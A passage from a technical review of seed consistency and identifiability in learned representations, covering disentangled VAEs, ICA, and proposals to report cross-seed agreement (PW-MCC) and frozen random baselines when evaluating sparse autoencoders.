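Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) used this bias to select models without labels in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*. They assumed that disentangled representations are all alike, while entangled ones differ from one another. According to Rolínek's theory, well-aligned VAEs trained on the same data should differ only in the order and sign of their units, while poorly aligned ones should also differ by a rotation. The evidence that entangled representations differ was mostly empirical, from studies in which networks with similar performance had learned different internal representations.

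Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), trains many seeds at each setting and compares pairs of models. For each pair it computes the absolute similarity $R(a,b)$ between every unit $a$ of one model and every unit $b$ of the other, based on how they respond across the data set. A unit $b$ then contributes

$$\frac{\big(\max_a R(a,b)\big)^2}{\sum_a R(a,b)}$$

to the score. A unit with one perfect match and no other similar unit contributes 1. If a 45-degree rotation splits it evenly between two units, with a similarity of 0.71 to each, it contributes only 0.35. The formula thus penalises both weak matches and shared ones. UDR averages over the units of both models, leaves out units that ignore the image, and gives each model its median score across all comparisons.

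Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 3,600 of the models that Locatello and colleagues had trained. UDR's average rank correlation with four scores based on the true factors was 0.54 when each model was compared only with others at the same setting, and 0.60 when it was compared with models at all settings. The four scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with each other, so UDR predicted a supervised score nearly as well as another supervised score did. But its correlation with MIG ranged from 0.40 to 0.81 depending on the data set and type of VAE, so it was less dependable in individual cases.

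UDR also predicted results on later tasks. Its correlation with a measure of fairness in classification was 0.80, compared with 0.72 for the supervised scores. This partly answers the problem Locatello and colleagues had raised. The label-free quantities they tested all came from single runs, whereas comparing several runs helped identify which ones had worked.

*Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) describes UDR as inferring that models are more likely to be disentangled when they are highly similar to each other. Duan and colleagues list several ways this inference can fail. One good model among many bad ones gets a low score because no other model is similar to it. Models that capture only some of the factors often score higher than models that capture them all, because current methods tend to give up some factors to separate the rest more cleanly. A measure of SAE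 consistency could have the same weakness if it favours dictionaries that contain only the features that are easiest to find.

### When the shared bias is wrong

Duan and colleagues say the assumption that disentangled models are alike holds for a "non-adversarial dataset". Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, built data sets that violate this condition. They trained a β-VAE many times and picked its most and least disentangled runs. They then trained another network to make small changes to the images, so that the entangled run's units became better for reconstruction and the disentangled run's units became worse. The factors stayed the same, and the altered images looked much like the originals.

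The table shows average MIG scores over ten seeds on Shapes3D, a data set of simple rendered scenes. The last column is a control with random noise of the same maximum size.

| Method | Original images | Altered images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

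All four VAEs got much worse on the altered images but not on the noisy ones. Their earlier success therefore depended on a match between the true factors and the directions in which the original images vary most. PCL, which is not a VAE and learns from the order of images in time, was unaffected. SlowVAE also uses time and was developed as an identifiable model, but its score fell from 0.53 to 0.13. A proof that a model is identifiable doesn't guarantee that training relies on the assumption behind the proof.

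This result limits what we can conclude from UDR, because Duan and colleagues validated it on the original versions of dSprites and Shapes3D, where the VAEs' bias suits the factors. The alteration makes one set of wrong axes better for reconstruction, so runs could agree on those axes and get a high UDR score. We can't tell from the MIG scores alone whether they did, but the scores show that the method's shared bias can favor axes other than the true factors. The same risk arises when every SAE merges the same two features.

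### Repeated runs in independent component analysis

Researchers used repeated runs to judge reliability well before disentangled VAEs. Himberg and Hyvärinen's *ICASSO* runs an independent component analysis (ICA) algorithm many times and groups similar components into clusters. It scores each cluster by the average similarity inside it minus the average similarity to components outside it. A component that appears in every run forms a tight, isolated cluster with a score near 1.

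Himberg and Hyvärinen tested the software on magnetic recordings of brain activity, using 15 runs with 20 components each. Several of the most reliable clusters had known causes, including eye movements, the heartbeat and a digital watch. The fourth most reliable component recurred even under other settings, but nobody knew what it represented. They called it "extremely interesting" because it was so stable, although its stability could not show whether it came from the brain or from something else.

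ICA is closer to SAEs than VAEs are, because it has a linear decoder and a uniqueness theorem, but its runs still differed. Himberg and Hyvärinen explain that real data never follow the ICA model exactly, so there may be many equally good local optima, and that the algorithm can also get stuck in poor ones. They separate both problems from the error due to limited data. Changing the initial values on fixed data tests the algorithm, and resampling the data with fixed initial values tests the effect of a limited sample. Most SAE studies make only the first comparison.

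### Adding information

After the impossibility theorem, one line of work tried to make the factors identifiable by giving the model more information. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) let the prior depend on another observed variable, such as a class label or the time of each observation. They prove that, under certain conditions, the factors are then unique up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear rescaling of each one.

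A small example shows why this can help. Suppose two independent normal factors both have variance 1 in one class of images, but have variances 4 and 1 in another. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees leaves the distribution of the first class unchanged. In the second class, the rotated coordinates have a correlation of 0.6, so they are no longer independent. Requiring independence within every class therefore rules out the rotated axes, which would not be possible with the first class alone.

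Another option is to restrict the decoder. In their work on statistical and structural identifiability, Nelson and colleagues prove that if a decoder roughly preserves distances, the representations from different runs are nearly the same up to a rotation, reflection or shift. Linear ICA can then remove the rotation. A plain autoencoder followed by ICA was competitive with some of the best disentanglement methods on several benchmarks. The theory guarantees only that runs agree. Concluding that they have found the true factors requires a similar assumption about how the data arose.

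### What carries over to sparse autoencoders

The impossibility theorem does not apply to SAEs, because their decoders are linear. The function $f$ in the example with position and size bends space as well as rotating it, and a linear decoder can't undo the bending. Sparse codes and a linear decoder together make uniqueness possible, under conditions that real SAEs may not meet. Neither is enough alone. A linear decoder with Gaussian codes still allows any rotation, and Khemakhem and colleagues prove that a model with an unrestricted decoder is unidentifiable under any fixed prior, including a sparse one. The theorem therefore can't explain seed dependence in SAEs as it does in VAEs.

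The VAE studies used data with known factors, so Duan and colleagues could measure how well agreement predicted correctness across thousands of models, and Zietlow and colleagues could show that a shared bias had produced the good scores. Neither is possible for an SAE trained on a language model, where the true features are unknown. The nearest equivalent is synthetic data, where agreement has sometimes overstated accuracy and sometimes understated it. Even a correlation of 0.6 between SAE consistency and correctness would be informative, but no one has measured that correlation on a real network.

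The choice of known factors was also partly arbitrary. Duan and colleagues point out that we can describe a colour by its hue and saturation or by its amounts of red, green and blue. A supervised score measures agreement with the description its designer chose, so a model that learns another equally valid one scores lower. Some of the seed variance in these scores may come from runs that learned different valid descriptions.

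### Intervening on a network

An SAE is meant to recover the variables that a network uses, rather than the factors behind a set of images. Nelson and colleagues argue that this makes disagreement between SAEs more serious, because if the goal is to find the network's true mechanism, two SAEs that give different mechanisms "cannot both be correct". Researchers can also check a proposed feature without labels by changing the network's activations and observing the effect on its output. With photographs, they usually cannot go back and change one factor in the scene.

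Interventions can distinguish between two sets of axes if the network treats them differently. Suppose later layers apply a separate ReLU to each of two coordinates, $p$ and $q$. Changing $p$ then affects only one ReLU, while changing $(p+q)/\sqrt{2}$ and keeping $(p-q)/\sqrt{2}$ fixed affects both. This is a reason to prefer $p$ and $q$, even if both pairs reconstruct the activations equally well.

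But a network can carry out a definite computation without having one correct list of features. Suppose later layers use only $p^2 + q^2$. On the turned axes, $p' = (p+q)/\sqrt{2}$ and $q' = (p-q)/\sqrt{2}$, and

$$p'^2 + q'^2 = p^2 + q^2 .$$

We can describe any change to $p$ and $q$ as a change to $p'$ and $q'$, and both descriptions correctly predict its effect. No experiment on the network could distinguish between them. Two SAEs that found these different axes would both be correct, but neither list of features would be unique.

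In a related case, Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, we can always replace an SAE's encoder with another that is equally accurate but activates different latents on some inputs. If both encoders reconstruct an activation exactly, the rest of the network receives the same vector either way, so its behaviour can't show which set of latents was right for that input. An intervention shows the effect of removing a particular latent's contribution, which is useful to know whether or not the latent belongs to a unique list.

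So far, there is little evidence that more consistent SAEs are better for interventions. Nelson and colleagues compared four types of SAE on Pythia-160M and found that the one that allows negative values was the most consistent. But the ordinary TopK SAE did better at correcting a biased classifier (0.381 compared with 0.330) and at removing one concept without disturbing others (0.043 compared with 0.031). Both tests set latents to zero. Nelson and colleagues suggest that this may favour ordinary TopK SAEs in the bias test, because zero clearly means that a concept is absent when latents can't be negative. Similarly, Locatello and colleagues found that higher disentanglement scores in VAEs did not reliably reduce the number of labelled examples needed for a later task.

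## The proposal to make consistency a standard evaluation measure

Papers that introduce a new SAE usually report how well it reconstructs activations and how many latents it activates per input. In a paper that appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, Song and colleagues argue that such papers should also report consistency across seeds, measured by PW-MCC (the average similarity of matched decoder vectors). They recommend the measure mainly for work on SAE design, for benchmarks and for SAEs that other researchers will reuse.

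PW-MCC needs at least two runs with identical settings, and in Song and colleagues' experience two or three give a stable average. Each of their runs took less than two days on one GPU, but the extra runs double or triple the training compute whatever the size of the SAE. They accept that for a one-off study of a particular network, longer training or a wider search over settings may be a better use of that compute. They ask researchers who skip the measure to mention the omission as a limitation.

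Under the proposal, a high consistency score isn't proof of quality. Consistent latents can still be meaningless or incomplete, and explanations based on them can sound plausible without describing what the network does. A low score doesn't rule out useful exploration either.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) made stronger claims a year earlier in *Position*, where they wanted consistency to become "an essential evaluation criterion" for the field. They wrote that TopK training directly optimises for the conditions of the uniqueness theorem. The 2026 version says only that TopK SAEs can be consistent if they meet those conditions, and that nobody can verify one of those conditions from a finite dataset. *Position* also attributed Paulo and Belrose's 30% overlap to standard SAEs, but it came from TopK SAEs, the type whose consistency *Position* emphasised. The 2026 version drops the attribution.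 Both versions report the same main measurements, including the score of about 0.80 for TopK.

### Reusing SAEs and repeating results

One argument for the proposal is that labelling an SAE's latents takes a lot of work, and researchers can reuse the labels if a newly trained SAE has the same latents. People who all use one public SAE can already share labels, even if another seed would have produced different latents. Consistency matters to them only when they replace the SAE or treat a latent as evidence about the network.

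If they do replace it, PW-MCC is a reasonable guide to how many labels will carry over, since matched pairs with a high cosine usually had similar explanations. It is a weaker guide for interventions. Li made copies of SAEs that kept every decoder vector in place but moved the encoder vectors to different latents, so each latent wrote the same direction as its match but fired on different inputs. PW-MCC would be 1, yet the effect of removing a latent was never close to the effect of removing its match. Ordinary training wouldn't produce a case this extreme, but the effects also weren't close for Li's ordinary matched pairs between 30% and 88% of the time.

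Song and colleagues also note that steering a model or removing latents from it assumes that the targeted features are well defined. This is a good reason to check whether those particular latents reappear under a new seed, which an average over the whole dictionary can't show. Suppose a researcher describes a circuit of ten latents. On GPT-2, the average latent had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another SAE. If the ten reappear independently at that rate, another SAE will contain all of them only about 6% of the time ($0.75^{10}$). If each instead reappears in at least 95% of SAEs, the figure is about 60% or more.

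Two or three runs are too few to identify such latents. With two comparison SAEs, a latent's estimated reappearance rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

### Choosing how many latents to activate

The reconstruction error of a TopK SAE falls as $k$ rises, so researchers can't use it to choose $k$. The post *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* disputes the common assumption that any reasonable $k$ is equally valid. Song and colleagues propose using PW-MCC to guide the choice instead.

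There is a good theoretical reason why it might help. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers activations that all lie along one direction $v$. One latent is enough for positive multiples of $v$, but a TopK SAE with $k = 2$ can use two:

$$d_+ = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u,$$

where $u$ is perpendicular to $v$. The parts along $u$ cancel when both latents fire equally, so the SAE reconstructs every such activation exactly. (A second pair pointing the opposite way covers negative multiples.) Another SAE can do the same with a different perpendicular direction $u'$. The cosine between its decoder vectors and those of the first SAE is then $\pm\cos^2\theta$, or about 0.03 in size when $\theta$ is 80 degrees. Both SAEs have zero error, and only a comparison between them would reveal that the data do not determine the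 dictionary.

In this example, $k$ is too large. Song and colleagues argue that agreement also falls when $k$ is too small, so agreement should peak at the best value. The evidence for this is weak. Their synthetic test measured only accuracy, and on language models agreement mostly fell as $k$ rose. Gemma-2-2B is an exception, but that result comes from only two seeds.

If agreement simply falls as $k$ rises, it doesn't identify a correct value of $k$. Agreement is higher with fewer active latents, while reconstruction is better with more, so the researcher still has to choose between them. Song and colleagues warn about high agreement with poor reconstruction, but this doesn't help much because reconstruction always gets worse as $k$ falls and they don't say what counts as poor.

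PW-MCC is more useful for comparing SAEs that reconstruct about equally well, since these can still differ in stability, as the L1 and TopK SAEs on GPT-2 did.

### SAEs as useful decompositions

Because SAEs trained with different seeds disagree, Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a complete list of the features a network uses. They see feature discovery as a search for useful ways to divide the space into categories, which can themselves be divided further. On this view, two SAEs may differ because each divides the space in a different useful way.

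Song and colleagues reply that a decomposition is more useful to science when its parts are stable. That depends on what the researcher wants to do with the decomposition.

Exploration doesn't require stable latents. A latent that appears in only one SAE can still give a researcher a hypothesis about the network to test in other ways. Finding a single direction for steering doesn't require stability either. If adding the direction to a model's activations has the desired effect, the researcher can keep using it, even if no other seed would have found it.

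Describing a circuit is more demanding, because the description is supposed to be about the network. Song and colleagues argue that a circuit is hard to trust if the features used to describe it change between runs. This argument is strong against circuits described latent by latent, but weaker if the runs use different axes for the same subspace, because a description in terms of the subspace could then be stable even though the latents aren't.

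Claims that a feature is absent need the most evidence. If a safety auditor finds no latent for deception, the SAE may have missed the feature. Suppose only 5% of runs produce a latent for it. The auditor would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of finding it at least once, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. High consistency would not solve this problem, because every run might miss the same feature, so the auditor needs separate evidence about what the SAEs fail to cover.

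### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether common measures can distinguish an ordinary SAE from one that is largely unable to learn. They trained some SAEs with the decoder vectors fixed at random values and others with the encoder vectors fixed. In a third type, the "soft-frozen" SAE, each decoder vector could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

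The frozen SAEs did surprisingly well. On interpretability, which tests whether a language model can use a latent's explanation to predict when it fires, they scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. On sparse probing, which tests how well one latent detects a concept, they scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for ordinary SAEs and 0.50 for guessing. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering other facts about Paris. The frozen SAEs scored 0.73 on this test and the ordinary ones 0.72.

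These figures come from different types of frozen SAE, as the results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No frozen SAE matched the ordinary one on every measure. Across two language models, ordinary SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, though often by small margins.

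The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than its name suggests. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned feature, far above the roughly 0.10 expected by chance for the best match in an SAE of this size. Its good results may therefore reflect partial learning. The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner test, and its probing score of 0.69 is harder to attribute to partial learning. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will track almost any concept by chance.

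They didn't measure agreement between seeds, but we can estimate what it would be. Two frozen decoders with independent, evenly spread random directions would agree only at the chance level. For soft-frozen decoders, suppose that two latents start from unrelated directions $w$ and $w'$ and both move as far as they can towards the same feature $f$. If the three directions are perpendicular,

$$a = 0.8\,w + 0.6\,f, \qquad b = 0.8\,w' + 0.6\,f, \qquad a \cdot b = 0.36 .$$

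Song and colleagues measured a PW-MCC of 0.74 for ordinary BatchTopK SAEs of similar width on the same layer. PW-MCC should therefore separate these SAEs from ones with frozen or soft-frozen decoders much more clearly than probing does. It might fail to detect a frozen encoder, because the decoder can still learn. Paulo and Belrose's strict rule would detect it, since the encoder vectors of two such SAEs would be unrelated.

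All this assumes that the seeds are independent. If two SAEs with frozen decoders shared a seed, their decoders would be identical and PW-MCC would be exactly 1, even though neither decoder had been trained.

The frozen SAEs also give some support to the pragmatic view. If random directions work almost as well for probing, then probing hardly depends on finding the same latents as other seeds. A dictionary with a low PW-MCC would be arbitrary but could still be useful for this task.

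### Objections to the score

A researcher who tries to maximise PW-MCC may end up with an SAE that underrepresents rare features, because rare latents agree less across seeds. Song and colleagues' figures suggest that this incentive is small. In their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, removing the 2,669 rarest latents in their frequency table, about a sixth of the total, would raise the average similarity only from 0.83 to 0.85. A gain of that size could still change which of two closely matched methods ranks higher. Song and colleagues acknowledge the risk and call for SAEs that learn rare features more consistently.

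An overall average can hide poor matches among rare latents. In the same figures, if the 127 rarest latents had all had a cosine of zero with their matches, the average would have fallen by only 0.004. Song and colleagues address this by breaking the score down by frequency, which is a clear improvement. Publishing the full distribution of cosines would also show the wide variation within each frequency group.

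Researchers can also raise the score without making the dictionary any better determined, for example by giving all runs the same starting weights, training them together, or letting each SAE learn many copies of the same latents. The score alone doesn't show whether any of these happened. Readers can judge whether runs shared starting weights or were trained together only if the paper explains exactly how the runs differed. Counting near-duplicate latents within each SAE would reveal the copies.

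The objection that stable latents may be unfaithful is harder to answer. Song and colleagues recommend combining PW-MCC with separate tests of faithfulness. But causal editing appears to be such a test, and a soft-frozen SAE did as well on it as an ordinary one, so these tests need baselines too. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three types of frozen SAE on the same data and reporting the gap on each measure, with several seeds where possible. Their SAEs took about 12 hours each on one GPU, so testing a new SAE and three baselines with three seeds each would take about 144 GPU-hours.

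### What researchers report now

SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, supplies several of the measures in these studies, including sparse probing, causal editing and the effect of reconstructions on a model's predictions. Each measure scores one SAE at a time, so none requires a second seed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* used SAEBench to check the quality of its pooled SAE but measured stability separately, with its own training runs.

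The public Gemma Scope SAEs share a seed, so users must train more SAEs to measure consistency across seeds. Paulo and Belrose, by contrast, released the SAEs from all their runs.

Several papers from 2026 report agreement between seeds, but they measure it differently. Jedryszek and Crook give an average nearest-neighbour cosine and two counts of matched latents. Brzozowski and Chung use the nearest-neighbour average in their work on aligned training, and Liu divides that average by the chance level. *PhysSAE* gives the mean and median cosine after one-to-one matching, and the shares of latents with a cosine above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Because of these differences, readers can compare SAEs within each paper but rarely between papers.

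*PhysSAE* is an applied study, and Song and colleagues consider the measure optional for such studies. Reporting the low average consistency was still useful, because it gave readers a reason not to rely heavily on individual latents.

### A fuller report

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* recommends reporting three things alongside reconstruction: decoder agreement and its chance level, agreement of activations on new data, and a check against known features or downstream effects. In its experiments, longer training raised decoder agreement, but the activation and functional measures lagged. A decoder score alone could therefore make two SAEs look more alike than they are.

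Together with the other evidence, this suggests a report with five parts:

| Part | What to do | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Independent starts | Vary the initial encoder and decoder weights, the data order and anything computed in advance | Agreement that comes from a shared starting point |
| Chance level | Apply the same measure to random dictionaries of the same size | Mistaking chance similarity for agreement |
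| Breakdown by frequency | Give the score for each frequency group, the number of dead latents and the spread of cosines | An average that hides rare or dead latents |
| Activation agreement | Correlate the activations of matched latents on new data | Latents that write the same direction but fire on different inputs |
| Functional check | Remove a latent and its match in turn, and compare the effects on the network's output | Latents that look alike but do different things |

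The random dictionaries should be drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations, as Korznikov and colleagues did for some of their frozen decoder vectors. Directions of high variance are more common in such a distribution, so the random vectors are more similar to each other than evenly spread ones. If one direction dominates the activations, even unrelated dictionaries could get a high PW-MCC, and a chance level based on evenly spread vectors would be too low.

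The functional check is the slowest to run because it repeats the network's later layers for every latent removed. Li's comparison at the SAE's own layer is faster and rarely disagreed with the full check. Researchers can also test a sample, as Li did with 128 latents from each SAE. Most of the remaining compute goes to training the extra SAEs, and one set of runs with independent seeds is enough for all five parts.
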